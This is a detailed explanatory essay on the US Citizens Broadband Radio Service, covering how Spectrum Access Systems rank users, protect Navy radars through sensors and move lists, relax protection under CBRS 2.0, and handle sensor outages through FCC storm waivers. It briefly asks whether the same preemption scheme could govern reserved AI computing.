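# Three-tier spectrum sharing in the US Citizens Broadband Radio Service, and whether it could govern reserved computing

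## The band and its three tiers of users

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) is a band of radio frequencies in the United States, from 3550 to 3700 megahertz (MHz), that three groups of users share in a fixed order of priority. Military radars come first, holders of licenses bought at auction come second, and anyone with approved equipment comes third. Automated coordinators called Spectrum Access Systems (SASs) set the frequencies and power each commercial base station may use, and they switch it to other frequencies or stop its transmissions when a higher-priority user needs the frequencies. Two agencies oversee the arrangement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates private, state and local use of radio, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the federal government's own use. Full commercial service began in January 2020.

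### Interference and idle channels

A radio channel is a range of frequencies that a transmitter sends on and a receiver tunes to. The receiver picks up everything that arrives in that range. If two transmitters use the same channel and their signals reach the receiver at similar strength, the receiver cannot separate them, and the link slows down or fails. US regulators call this interference harmful when it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service, or endangers a service that safety depends on.

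Signals weaken with distance, so another pair of radios can use the same channel if they are far enough away. The FCC calculated in *Amendment of the Commission’s Rules with Regard to Commercial Operations* (2012), the proposal from which CBRS grew, that a signal at 3.5 gigahertz (3500 MHz) has 29 percent less range than one at 2.5 gigahertz and 75 percent less than one in the old cellular band at 850 MHz, in open air and with all else equal. The shorter range makes sharing easier because unrelated systems can operate closer together, though mobile carriers counted it against the band.

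The radars are very powerful, and there are few of them. NTIA's *3500-3650 MHz* (2014), an inventory of federal use, describes an air traffic control radar that the Navy operates on aircraft carriers and large amphibious assault ships, routinely in and around ports and close to the coast. Three more of these radars operate on land, in Maryland, Mississippi and Florida. Typical radars in this range send peak power of 640 kilowatts to a megawatt into the antenna, while the strongest CBRS base station is allowed to radiate about 50 watts in a 10 MHz channel. A channel that a carrier's radar is using off Norfolk, Virginia, can be idle in Nebraska, and it becomes idle off Norfolk once the ship leaves.

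Regulators had nonetheless reserved such bands for the military nationwide, because a separate band is the simplest protection against interference. The FCC acknowledged in 2012 that many military uses of these bands were highly localized, which left large amounts of spectrum that others could use without causing interference.

### Exclusive, unlicensed and ranked use

Under exclusive licensing, one company holds the sole right to use certain frequencies in an area, usually after winning an auction. It can plan an expensive network with confidence, but nobody else may transmit even where it has built nothing. Under unlicensed use, such as Wi-Fi, anyone may operate a compliant device, but they must accept any interference they receive and stop if the device causes harmful interference.

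Ranked sharing combines the two. In the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission’s Rules with Regard to Commercial Operations* (2015), the order that created CBRS, the agency described a framework that "selects, automatically, the best approach based on local supply and demand". Where few people want the channels, the bottom tier gives them cheap entry much as Wi-Fi does. Where many want them, an auction decides who gets protection. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), part of the online edition of federal regulations, give the tiers these rights and duties:

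| Tier | Who is in it | What it may use | Whom it must protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Federal users, chiefly military radar; existing satellite earth stations; for a limited period, older wireless broadband licensees | Their existing frequencies | Nobody in the tiers below |
| Priority Access License (PAL) holders | Winners of county licenses at auction | One 10 MHz channel per license, between 3550 and 3650 MHz | Incumbents and other PAL holders |
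| General Authorized Access (GAA) users | Anyone eligible who registers approved equipment with a SAS | Any frequencies in the band that no higher tier is using nearby | Incumbents and PAL holders |

Commercial users must avoid interfering with the radars and accept any interference from them, and everyone who registers a base station has to acknowledge that risk. GAA users have no protection from one another either. Within the top tier, the older broadband licensees were protected from newcomers but had to protect the radars and the earth stations. The one exception to the military's protection is airborne radar, which the FCC still allows federal agencies to use in the band but does not protect from CBRS users.

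The 150 MHz band is divided into fifteen channels of 10 MHz each. PALs exist only in the lower ten, with at most seven in any county and at most four per holder. So where no incumbent is active, GAA users have at least 80 MHz, even if every PAL holder is transmitting. The FCC had first proposed to reserve for GAA users half of whatever the incumbents left free. Verizon objected that PAL holders could then lose capacity they had won at auction whenever a radar reduced the total, and the agency switched to fixed amounts. Even these amounts are not guaranteed, because incumbents can displace both lower tiers. The SAS picks the channel for each PAL and may change it.

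A PAL holder is protected only around its active base stations. The SAS draws a contour around each one where the calculated signal has fallen to −96 dBm per channel, about a quarter of a trillionth of a watt. The channel is reserved for the holder inside this contour. GAA users may use the same channel elsewhere in the county, but they must give way when the holder builds there. The SAS stops protecting a base station that has not contacted it for seven days, so a holder cannot keep others out with inactive equipment.

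This use-or-share rule was one of the most disputed parts of the scheme. AT&T wanted free users admitted to licensed channels only if the holder had still not used them at the end of its term. The FCC replied that this would leave the channels unused in the meantime and reward hoarding. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the free tier would have better rights than the paid one, since free users could enter licensed channels but licensees could not do the reverse. This objection was weak because a licensee may register additional base stations as GAA users, on the same terms as everyone else, and the FCC expected most licensees to do so. Defining "use" was harder. The FCC left the definition open in 2015 and wrote the contour into the rules in 2016.

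### One base station, from registration to first transmission

Suppose a hospital in an inland county has no license but wants a private network across its grounds. It buys an outdoor base station, known in the rules as a Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device (CBSD). The FCC must have certified the model, and a professional must install it because it is in the higher of two power classes.

The installer registers the CBSD with a SAS. The registration includes the device's position to within 50 meters horizontally and 3 meters vertically, its antenna height, serial number and FCC identifier, the requested status (here GAA), and a contact. For this power class, it also includes the antenna's gain, beamwidth, direction and tilt. The SAS checks the FCC identifier against the FCC's list of certified equipment. The hospital's device is then registered but does not yet have permission to transmit.

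Next the SAS works out which channels are open there and at what power. It uses its own records of nearby base stations, the other SASs' records, and reports from the Environmental Sensing Capability (ESC), a network of coastal sensors that detect military radar. Suppose the FCC has sold all seven PALs in the county, but only three of the holders have base stations close enough for the hospital's signal to interfere with them. The hospital can't use those three channels, but the other twelve, or 120 MHz, are open, provided no nearby satellite earth station needs protection. If all seven holders were operating nearby, eight channels would remain.

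The SAS then issues a grant, permission for this one CBSD to use stated frequencies at up to a stated power. "Grant" is the industry's term; in the federal rules, the SAS "authorizes" CBSDs and assigns them frequencies. Once the SAS gives the go-ahead, the base station starts transmitting, and the hospital's phones and tablets may join after decoding an authorization signal from it. A PAL holder follows the same steps but requests priority status, and its base station gets a protection contour.

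The hospital's access can be revoked at any moment. If the SAS orders the CBSD to change frequency or power, or to stop transmitting, the CBSD has 60 seconds to comply, and the phones and tablets have 10 seconds after the CBSD passes the order on. If the hospital moves the base station to another building, it has to switch the station off and register it again. The SAS may put a neighbor's GAA base station on the same channel, and the two operators are then expected to sort out the interference between them. GAA users don't have to buy a license, but a SAS's operator may charge them a reasonable fee.

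### From the 2010 study to the 2020 start

In June 2010 President Obama told federal agencies to find 500 MHz for wireless broadband within ten years. The usual method was to move federal users out of a band and sell it, which is slow because those users need somewhere else to go. NTIA had until October to name bands that could open within five years, so it looked for bands where new users could work around federal systems that stayed in place. *An Assessment of the Near-Term Viability of Accommodating Wireless Broadband Systems* (2010) recommended 3550 to 3650 MHz, leaving out 3500 to 3550 MHz to keep some distance from the high-power radars below 3500 MHz.

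That dealt with the cost of relocation, but FCC staff estimated that about 60 percent of the population lived inside exclusion zones, where commercial base stations could not operate. NTIA had drawn these zones along the coasts and around some land sites to separate the newcomers from the existing users, and its model assumed that commercial networks would use tall, powerful towers. The zones also protected the newcomers' receivers, which a naval radar could overwhelm.

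The three tiers came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which argued in July 2012 that clearing federal bands for exclusive commercial use could not go on indefinitely. It recommended ranking users and managing their access through a database, like the one that already let unlicensed devices use vacant television channels. The FCC took this up in its December 2012 proposal and paired it with small cells, low-power base stations that can work much closer to a radar than a tower can. It proposed reserving the middle tier for users with a special need for reliability, such as hospitals, utilities and local governments. A year later it dropped that restriction and opened the tier to almost anyone, with an auction where applicants outnumbered channels.

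The 2015 rules addressed the zones, whose area NTIA had by then agreed to cut by about 77 percent. NTIA had also agreed to use sensors to open the rest, so that commercial users near the coast would have to yield only when a radar was present. CommLawBlog quoted Commissioner Michael O'Rielly's warning that the smaller zones still included several of the country's largest cities. The FCC also expanded the band to include the 50 MHz above 3650 MHz, where some broadband providers already operated.

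Several large carriers and equipment makers, including Verizon and AT&T, asked the FCC to start with ordinary licenses in part of the band and add the free tier there once someone had proved that a SAS worked. The FCC refused. It reasoned that even two tiers would need an automated coordinator, and that licensees with fixed channels and indefinite renewals might never let a third tier in. The first reason is weaker, because coordinating two tiers is simpler than coordinating three. The second is hard to rebut, because the transition would fail if permanent licensees kept the third tier out.

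The 2015 licenses covered census tracts, which turned out to be a poor fit for mobile networks. New York City alone has 2,168 tracts, averaging less than a sixth of a square mile, apparently smaller than the area one base station covers. Neighboring licensees would have to limit their power or coordinate at every border between tracts. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2018) replaced about 74,000 tracts with some 3,200 counties and made the licenses longer and renewable. Defenders of the tracts had argued that small areas would let a wider range of local users bid. The FCC judged that counties were still small enough for those users, and it had already declined T-Mobile's request to turn the whole band over to PALs.

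According to the FCC's chronology, the agency approved the first three sensor networks in April 2019 and let five SAS administrators begin initial service that September. RCR Wireless' *FCC gives CBRS the nod for full commercial deployment* reported that this trial included a formal 30-day period of extra scrutiny. On January 27, 2020, the FCC certified four of the five for full commercial service. The auction of PALs came later that year, so the band opened with only its top and bottom tiers in use.

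Ranked sharing has operated in the band since 2020. The Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* (2026), a summary of an expert panel, reports more than 430,000 devices in over 80 percent of US counties. A cable industry representative said there had been no cases of interference with the Navy. The panelists could not agree on what would count as success.

The second question is whether the band's method of preemption, in which a higher-ranked user takes capacity back from a lower-ranked one, suits reserved computing. Reserved computing is processing capacity on AI chips held for a stated class of user, such as government agencies or safety researchers. Reserved chips can sit idle just as a radar's channels can, so letting others use them until the priority user arrives is appealing. But a base station that loses its channel can often move to another within a minute, while a computing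 job that loses its chips may lose hours of work unless its progress was saved recently.

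## How a Navy radar takes channels back

When an aircraft carrier approaching Norfolk, Virginia, switches on its air traffic control radar, sensors on the coast detect the signal, and the SASs clear the frequencies by moving base stations to other channels or silencing them. The FCC designed this process to run without the Navy's help, so nobody on board has to request a channel. Private companies must operate the sensors, and the rules limit what the sensors and SASs can reveal about a ship's movements to what the job requires.

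### From the first pulse to a clear channel

The water off Norfolk lies in a Dynamic Protection Area (DPA) named East-1. A DPA is a mapped zone where radars are protected from CBRS only while they are using the band. The coast of the contiguous United States has about 50 of them, according to New America's *CBRS 2.0 Frequently Asked Questions*, an industry explainer from June 2024. *CBRS Incumbent Protections and Encumbrances Overview* (Clegg, Gibson and colleagues, 2020), a guide by engineers from companies in the band, describes the size of these zones as a compromise. A large zone hides the ship's position, because an activation reveals only that a radar is somewhere inside the zone, but a small one needs fewer sensors and interrupts fewer base stations.

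The sensor network, the ESC, has to detect a radar signal of −89 dBm per megahertz, roughly a trillionth of a watt, within 60 seconds and with 99 percent probability, according to slides from the Wireless Innovation Forum, the industry body that writes the band's technical standards. Because it has to do this while base stations are transmitting nearby, SASs limit the interference that reaches the sensors, counting low-power stations up to 40 kilometers away and high-power ones up to 80. The quiet areas around the sensors, called whisper zones, reduce the capacity available to commercial users even when no ship is offshore.

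Once a sensor detects the radar, the ESC reports the zone and frequencies to the SASs that subscribe to it, and those SASs treat East-1 as active on those frequencies. If the radar occupies one 10 MHz channel, stations on the other channels generally keep transmitting.

Section 96.15 of the rules, in the eCFR, gives a SAS 300 seconds from the ESC's report to confirm that an affected CBSD has suspended operation or moved to an unoccupied frequency. The ESC may take a minute to detect the radar before reporting it, so clearing the channel could take about six minutes even if everyone met their deadlines. If the president ordered a shutdown under the war powers in the Communications Act, SASs would not have the 300-second allowance and would have to pass on the order "as soon as technically possible", anywhere in the country.

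A SAS reaches a base station by replying to the station's regular check-ins, called heartbeats. Each reply either renews or suspends the station's permission to transmit. Until 2024, every station had to check in within 4 minutes and 59 seconds or stop transmitting, according to Communications Daily's *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users* (2024). A station that lost its internet connection therefore could not stay on a radar's channel for long.

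A displaced station needs a new grant for its new channel. A GAA user will usually look above 3650 MHz, because the shipborne radars operate mostly below it. PALs don't extend above 3650 MHz, so the SAS may temporarily assign a PAL holder another of the ten licensed channels. A new grant below 3650 MHz is at risk of suspension, though. *Why are only some of my grants in an area getting DPA suspensions?*, a post on a Google support forum, explains that SASs must put every new grant that overlaps a nearby DPA's protected frequencies on the list of grants to suspend. The grant may come off the list at the next daily recalculation, but if the radar switches to the new channel before then, the station may have to move again.

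### Sensors, bookings and permanent protection

East-1 is one of 105 zones that depend on sensors, according to a 2020 count by Clegg and colleagues that includes the zones around Alaska, Hawaii and the island territories. Eleven of the 105, mostly ports and harbors, extend below the CBRS band to 3500 MHz. The sensors don't cover those lower frequencies, so the SASs protect them from stray CBRS signals all the time. Within the band, the SASs must also treat any zone that sensors don't fully cover as active, so a sensor failure interrupts commercial service but leaves the radar protected.

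At some inland sites, such as Dahlgren and Wallops Island in Virginia and Patuxent River in Maryland, the military books its protection in advance. Defense Department staff enter a time and a frequency range in a portal that works like an online calendar, and the SASs check it regularly. In August 2023 the FCC ordered SAS administrators to use the department's own scheduling portal for designated military facilities (Communications Daily, 2024).

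Bookings can fail in ways that sensors can't. On August 24, 2023, importing one new portal zone accidentally activated every channel in the portal zones, according to *Non-Coastal DPA Suspensions*, a forum notice to users of Google's SAS. The SAS suspended grants for about 90 minutes, including some above 3650 MHz, which coastal operators use to avoid radar.

In other zones, the SASs must assume that the radars are always on. These zones surround ground-based radars that work just below the CBRS band, at bases such as Camp Pendleton in California. The interference limit for these radars is much looser because it accounts for the filters in their receivers. There are also four exclusion zones, where CBRS may never operate on certain frequencies. Three are circles with an 80-kilometer radius around radar sites in Maryland, Mississippi and Florida, and the fourth is the Nevada Test and Training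 Range.

A zone's outline matters as much as its type. RCR Wireless described one DPA that stretched nearly 300 kilometers from Nevada to the Pacific and included Los Angeles, Las Vegas and Bakersfield. Officials split it into separate zones for airborne and ground operations so that fewer users on the ground would lose service.

### Which base stations have to move

Each DPA has a neighborhood, the area in which the SASs count base stations toward the total interference. Under the original method, the neighborhoods for high-power stations reached more than 450 kilometers on parts of the East Coast, where the land slopes gently to the sea. On the West Coast, where mountains block the signals, some were under 150 kilometers. Many stations inside a neighborhood never lose a channel. The SAS ranks the stations by the interference it predicts from each and removes the largest contributors until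 the total from the rest is under a limit. The grants it removes make up the move list.

*NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024), a briefing on federal measurements of the band, gives the limit for sensor-monitored coastal zones as −144 dBm per 10 MHz. That is about four billionths of a billionth of a watt, or about 63,000 times weaker than the signal at the edge of a PAL holder's protected contour. The calculation assumes a radar antenna 50 meters up with a beam 3 degrees wide.

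Decibels are logarithmic, so the total of *n* equal signals is the level of one plus 10 log₁₀ *n*. Suppose ten base stations share the radar's channel and each arrives at −150 dBm, well under the −144 dBm limit. Together they total −140 dBm, about two and a half times the permitted power. Four stations would total −143.98 dBm, just over the limit. Three total −145.2 dBm, so three may stay and the other seven go on the move list.

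The real calculation repeats this for many points and directions. *zkSAS* (Purbasha, Alom and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard steps for one channel. The SAS takes a set of points across the DPA and, for each point, sorts the neighborhood's grants from weakest to strongest by median interference. Then, for each direction the radar might face, it adds grants, starting with the weakest, and stops before their total interference exceeds the limit. Any grant left out for at least one point and direction goes on the list.

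*3.5 GHz Federal Incumbent Protection Algorithms*, by Souryal, Nguyen and LaSorte, showed that this method usually moves more transmissions than necessary. The steps suggest one reason. Suppose the ten stations in the example all lie west of the ship, and an eleventh lies to the south and arrives at −148 dBm. When the radar faces west, only three stations fit under the limit. The eleventh ranks above all ten, so it goes on the list too, though an antenna pointing west would barely pick it up. When the radar faces south, the eleventh is under the limit, so the Navy gains nothing by taking its channel.

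Signals also fluctuate over long paths, so the original method used many random values for the loss along each path instead of a single figure for each station. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, built the reference version that regulators use to test SASs. This version drew 2,000 values for each path and added up the stations' signals each time. The total had to be within the limit in 95 percent of the draws (the 95th percentile). In the example, if the total for the three remaining stations were 2 dB above its median in one draw out of ten, the 95th percentile would be −143.2 dBm and one of the three would have to leave the channel.

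Because the draws are random, two correct runs can produce different move lists. Souryal and Nguyen set out to remove this variation in *Deterministic Move Lists for Federal Incumbent Protection in the CBRS Band*. NIST allowed for it in its tests by adding a margin. It simulated 22,000 CBSDs around a DPA off San Diego, generated 100 move lists and found that a margin of 1.5 dB was enough.

The limit covers all base stations together, whichever company's SAS manages them. Each SAS therefore has to share detailed user data with the others and run the common algorithm, according to *Independent Calculation of Move Lists for Incumbent Protection* (2021). The SASs do this together once a day, and Google Cloud's documentation includes the move lists in what its SAS recalculates. So the list exists before any ship appears, and the 300 seconds are for delivering orders. If the daily run adds a grant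 to the list for a zone that is already active, the SAS suspends or terminates that grant then, under the Wireless Innovation Forum's standard (2018).

An operator whose station is suspended has little means of checking any of this. Purbasha and colleagues propose that the SAS send each suspended user a cryptographic proof that its grant fell above the cutoff, without revealing anyone else's data. In their prototype, verification took about a second on a small test blockchain, for lists of 50 to 500 grants. The proof would show that the suspension followed correctly from the interference figures, but the SAS would still supply those figures, and the proof would not show whether they were accurate.

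### What federal engineers have measured

The Defense Department asked for a study to measure whether the channels clear in time. NIST's *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (2021) describes that five-year study, run by the National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network (NASCTN), a group of federal agencies that tests spectrum sharing. NASCTN's members include NIST, NTIA, NASA and the Defense Department, so it is independent of the SAS companies but less clearly independent of the Defense Department, which owns the radars. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, designed and assembled the sensors.

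These sensors are separate from the ESC's and record the whole band. Near Norfolk, the sites include a port terminal and a tower at Hampton University. In San Diego, one sensor is on the USS Midway, a retired carrier that is now a museum. Another is at Camp Pendleton, inside an always-on zone. A control sensor is in Boulder, Colorado, far from any DPA. In an August 2026 presentation, *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification*, Sanders and Schumann report more than 20 sensor-years of data in total, with the equipment working over 95 percent of the time.

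In routine use, passive listening can time a station's departure only to within about a minute and a half, because each sensor steps through the band in 10 MHz channels, spends four seconds on each and returns to the same channel about every 90 seconds. That is coarse for a 300-second deadline. The sensor's own noise is −98 dBm per 10 MHz, about 40,000 times the −144 dBm limit, so it can record nearby stations leaving a channel but can't directly measure a total signal as faint as the limit.

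For that, the engineers have to rely on models, and McGillivray and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses. The industry had altered the positions and power levels in the base station data it gave them. They didn't know how much power a station was using at a given moment, or whether it was on. One nearby CBSD could dominate a reading. They were also unsure how closely each company's SAS follows the reference algorithm.

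The most useful tests have been the coordinated ones. Sanders and Schumann report that federal systems deliberately exercised the harbor DPAs at Norfolk and San Diego while the team measured the whole sequence by which CBRS vacates a channel. They call these campaigns the first of their kind but give no vacate times. NASCTN had earlier planned to test the ESC's sensors with a Navy ship and count how often they detected it correctly and how often they raised false alarms, but the presentation doesn't give those rates.

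NASCTN (2024) told reviewers of its test plan that the study would no longer try to validate the FCC's rules directly, because the outside data it had counted on "did not come to fruition". The team promised a final report with data and code, but the project page listed no findings when NIST updated it in March 2025. *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) Sensor Data Manual* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use the sensor data, which the program shares with interested parties.

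The cable industry says there have been no cases of interference with the Navy, which is consistent with how much margin is built into the system. This is weaker evidence than a measurement, because the industry uses the band, the public can't see when the zones were active, and a radar crew might not trace a brief loss of sensitivity to a base station ashore. The Navy's agreement in 2024 to accept less protection, after four years of sharing, is better evidence.

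### The looser protection of CBRS 2.0

Commercial users had been asking for that change. In 2023 a subcommittee of the Commerce Spectrum Management Advisory Committee (CSMAC), which advises NTIA, began interviewing people about lessons from the band. By July, CSMAC (2023) had called the process "likely overly conservative" and relayed requests for smaller neighborhoods, fewer compulsory check-ins and a model that accounted for buildings and trees.

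In June 2024 NTIA wrote to the FCC with changes that met several of these requests, which the industry calls CBRS 2.0. The changes required new operating procedures but no new FCC rules, and each SAS administrator had to pass tests before adopting the procedures.

The largest change to the calculation is in how much power the SASs assume each station transmits. They used to count every station as transmitting at full strength all the time. Now they may assume that a station transmits 80 percent of the time, because it takes turns with the phones, and that its network is 20 percent loaded. Together these give 16 percent of full power, a cut of 8 dB. In the earlier example, each station would count as −158 dBm and the ten would total −148 dBm. All ten could stay, and the limit would not force any station off until there were twenty-six.

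The SASs may also use the median loss along each path, which removes the random draws and the extra caution of the 95th percentile. For antennas no more than 6 meters above the ground and at least 250 meters from the DPA, they may subtract a typical loss caused by surrounding buildings and foliage.

These changes shrank the neighborhoods. In the modeling by McGillivray and colleagues, the East-1 neighborhood went from 368 kilometers to 80 for high-power stations mounted above 6 meters. NTIA (2024) estimated that 72 million more people would live where radar no longer interrupts commercial service, for a total of about 240 million. Texas accounted for 9.3 million of the increase and the Atlanta area for 4.2 million. These estimates count all residents, whether or not they use a CBRS network. According to New America's explainer, the population in areas where radar can interrupt low-power devices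 mounted below 6 meters fell from about 55 million to fewer than 10 million.

Outside the neighborhoods, stations no longer have to check in every five minutes. Communications Daily reported that most SASs would require a check-in within six hours, but slides from the Wireless Innovation Forum (2024) list 24 hours.

The lower assumed power could lead the model to underestimate interference, because a network at full load transmits about 7 dB more than the model now assumes. Across thousands of stations, busy and idle ones should average out, but a few close to the water could dominate the total, and they might all be busy on the same summer afternoon. The move list limits this risk because it removes the strongest contributors first. NASCTN's recordings could help check whether 20 percent is a fair average load.

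### Federal bookings

CBRS 2.0 did not address one of the complaints. Commercial users told CSMAC's subcommittee that federal agencies reserved more spectrum than expected during their events, and that operators needed better notice. A later CSMAC briefing called for an end to "the reservation of excessive amounts of spectrum for longer than expected periods". According to a summary by NCTA, the cable industry's trade group, the subcommittee's final report (listed under the December 2023 meeting on NTIA's *CSMAC Meetings* page) recommended resolving the problem of federal users reserving too much spectrum.

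How reliable that finding is depends on who the subcommittee interviewed. It had already listed over-reservation by July 2023, when it had completed 8 interviews from a list of 47 possible organizations. Most were with commercial users, and the federal interviews were still to come. Neither briefing included an estimate of the excess. Outsiders would struggle to produce one because the portal's bookings are not public and an operator sees only that it has lost its channels. The agencies may also have good reasons for booking widely, such as a test that could slip by a day or a radar that might need to change frequency.

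Still, the complaint is plausible, because agencies pay nothing for a booking and could leave a radar unprotected if they book too little time. The military can use a portal to claim channels it never uses, whereas in a zone controlled by sensors it has to transmit on a channel to claim it. The FCC nonetheless proposed in 2024 to use the portal in more places, possibly including parts of Alaska and Hawaii with difficult terrain. There is a good reason to do so, since commercial users want to be rid of the whisper zones that sensors require. CSMAC's subcommittee heard both that request and the complaint about excessive bookings. Replacing sensors with a portal would remove the need for whisper zones but give agencies more room to overbook.

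## What happens when the sensors lose power in a storm

The coastal sensors need electricity and a data link to the SASs, and a hurricane can cut off both. Their operator then cannot tell whether a radar is transmitting offshore. The FCC requires the DPA to activate automatically if an ESC can't accurately determine whether federal users are active. Base stations ashore then lose their channels, as they would if the sensors had detected a radar.

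A sensor outage may disrupt the band more than an aircraft carrier's radar does. A failed sensor can't show which channel a radar is on, so the SASs presumably have to clear every frequency that the zone protects. All ten licensed channels could close at once, and every station on the move list would then need spectrum above 3650 MHz.

The sensors are near the shore, where hurricanes tend to do the most damage, but the stations that depend on them can be far enough inland to still have power. When storms hit California in February 2024, Google asked the FCC for relief, noting that many of its customers had electricity or generators and used the service to follow the danger. The bureau replied in the FCC's *Google LLC Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2024).

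When a sensor fails, its operator has no backup source of information on radar activity. The federal rule on sensors, reproduced in FindLaw's *Environmental sensing capability*, forbids any connection to military databases, and the operator generally can't rely on government agencies to tell it where their radars are operating. These restrictions protect the secrecy of ship movements.

Later FCC orders trace the automatic activation to a conditional waiver that FCC staff issued in 2018, which let SASs replace the exclusion zones along the coast with DPAs. Since the sensors opened the coast to commercial users, it is consistent to end that access when they stop working. In 2024 the FCC proposed to write DPAs into its permanent rules, but its 2026 storm orders still cite the 2018 waiver.

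### The order for Tropical Storm Bertha

On July 21, 2026, with Tropical Storm Bertha forecast to reach the Florida Panhandle and Alabama that night, Federated Wireless, which runs both a SAS and a sensor network, asked the FCC to suspend the default. The FCC agreed two days later in *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026), which covers seven zones, East-3 and East-21 through East-26.

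Federated told the agency that power outages could activate these zones, affect about 60,000 CBSDs and disconnect millions of customers, including households, schools, and oil and gas companies. Some would need the service to keep track of the storm's dangers, and others would use it to help restore water and electricity.

Federated's figure of 60,000 is about one in seven of all the devices in the band, and the order does not explain how Federated arrived at it. Google's 2024 request counted only the stations on a move list and came to "hundreds" for five zones in California. Federated may have counted every station in the neighborhoods, including many that would have kept their channels. In January it had estimated 25,000 for six of the same seven zones, and the orders do not explain the increase. The claim of "millions" of customers is even less precise. If 25,000 stations served even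 two million people, each would average 80 customers, and a mobile carrier's customers could often fall back on its other bands.

The FCC can waive a wireless rule on either of two grounds. The first is that applying the rule would not serve its purpose and a waiver would be in the public interest. The second is that unique or unusual circumstances make the rule inequitable, unduly burdensome or contrary to the public interest, or leave the applicant no reasonable alternative. The bureau relied on the second. The first would have been hard to argue, since automatic activation is meant to protect radars that nobody can detect. In effect, the bureau accepted that the rule would serve its purpose but decided that the burden during a storm was too great.

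The waiver lifted the sensor operator's duties to detect radar signals and report them to the SASs, so Federated could treat the seven zones as inactive. The bureau attached five conditions:

1. The waiver applies only while a power or data outage prevents the sensors from communicating with Federated's SASs. A sensor that still works must still clear channels for a ship.
2. It ends on August 6, two weeks after the order, or as soon as the sensors have power and a data link again.
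3. Federated must confirm the restoration to the FCC, the Navy and the Department of War (the name these orders now use for the Defense Department) within three business days.
4. If Federated wants an extension, it must apply at least three business days before the waiver expires. It must show what it has done to reactivate the sensors and what remains to be done.
5. Federated must activate the zones immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of War tells it to.

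The Navy normally gets its channel without asking, but under the fifth condition, someone in the government has to notice during an outage that a radar needs protection and contact Federated. The need could easily arise, because after a hurricane amphibious ships sometimes come close to shore to fly in supplies by helicopter, and the large ones carry the protected radar.

The conditions require Federated to report when its sensors recover but not when they fail, so the Navy could know that a waiver was in force without knowing whether a given zone was unprotected. They also don't specify how soon "immediately" is, whereas the usual limit is 300 seconds.

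### From emergency to routine

In the Bertha order, the bureau cited sixteen earlier storm waivers, dating from September 2022 to April 2026. Eleven went to Federated alone, four to Google alone, and one to both companies and CommScope, another SAS administrator. Eight of the sixteen date from 2024 and none from 2025.

The bureau presented that list as examples. It leaves out Google's California waiver and a September 2024 waiver for Hurricane Helene, which Communications Daily's *Telecom Companies Prepare for Possible Category 4 Hurricane Helene* (2024) reported. The FCC's order for Hurricane Lowell (2026), adopted on September 4, adds Bertha and another waiver from August. Counting Lowell, the FCC issued at least 21 of these orders in four years.

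The first dealt with an emergency that had already happened. According to the FCC's *Federated Wireless Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2022), Hurricane Fiona had cut commercial power to the sensors that covered two zones off Puerto Rico. The sensors were running on generators that would soon run out of fuel, and refueling would be difficult or impossible. Their data links were also unreliable. According to Google's California request, one sensor site there had no power and a storm had physically damaged another.

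By the time of Helene, the bureau was granting waivers before the storm arrived. Communications Daily reported that it approved the Helene waiver the day before the expected landfall, with "the usual restrictions". None of the four 2026 orders below mentions a sensor that had already failed. The bureau calls these waivers precautionary, and some may never have taken effect, since each applies only if the sensors lose contact.

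| Storm | Base stations at risk (applicant's estimate) | Storm's arrival | Request filed | Order adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Fiona, Puerto Rico | Over 1,400 | Before the request | September 21, 2022 | September 22, 2022 |
| Rainstorms, California | Hundreds | Before the request | February 6, 2024 | February 8, 2024 |
| Winter Storm Fern, southern and eastern states | About 25,000 | Forecast for January 23, 2026 | January 21, 2026 | January 23, 2026 |
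| Typhoon Sinlaku, Guam | About 2,000 | Forecast for April 14, 2026 | April 13, 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| Tropical Storm Bertha, Florida and Alabama | About 60,000 | Forecast for July 21, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| Hurricane Lowell, Hawaii | About 500 | Forecast for September 7, 2026 | September 4, 2026 | September 4, 2026 |

All six orders contain the same five conditions, with little changed except names and dates. The requests have also become standardized. Federated listed the same customers, including oil and gas companies, in its requests for the Gulf Coast, Guam and Hawaii.

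Each order nonetheless finds "unique circumstances". This is legally defensible, because the test concerns the case at hand and no two storms are the same. But the deciding facts, a sensor without power and customers who need service, recur with every storm. In practice, the bureau has adopted a second rule for storms and applies it one order at a time.

### Who bears the cost of a fault

When the sensors fail, the FCC's default is to close the zone to commercial users. They lose service unnecessarily if no radar is there, but the closure rules out interference with a radar the sensors can't detect. It requires no action from the Navy or the FCC, and the sensor company can't avoid it by arguing that a ship is unlikely to be nearby. The Navy would be unlikely to accept sensors on terms that opened the band whenever they broke.

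Users in the lower tiers bear the burden of this certainty. Google told the FCC that automatic activation would affect both PAL and GAA stations. Move lists depend on interference, so a license bought at auction doesn't protect a station when a sensor fails. Users can't do much to protect themselves either. A hospital can buy a generator for its own base station, but it can't restore power to a sensor on the coast.

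How strict the default should be depends on how much harm interference and disconnection would do. If interfering with a radar would do twenty times as much harm as disconnecting the users, closing the zone makes sense only when there is more than a one in twenty chance that a radar is there. If a hurricane makes disconnection twice as harmful, the chance has to be above one in ten. The default closes the zone however small the chance is, while the waiver keeps it open until a government agency intervenes. Neither requires anyone to estimate how likely a ship is to be there, which the sensor companies could not do well.

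### Who decides, and how fast

The chief of the Mobility Division, part of the FCC's Wireless Telecommunications Bureau, signs these waivers under delegated authority, so the five commissioners who head the agency don't vote on them. Roger Noel signed all six in the table as division chief.

That keeps the process quick. Most of the requests in the table took a day or two, and Google's request for Hurricane Idalia (2023) took one day. Typhoon Mawar was an exception. It passed Guam on May 24, 2023, and the FCC issued its order (2023) on May 30.

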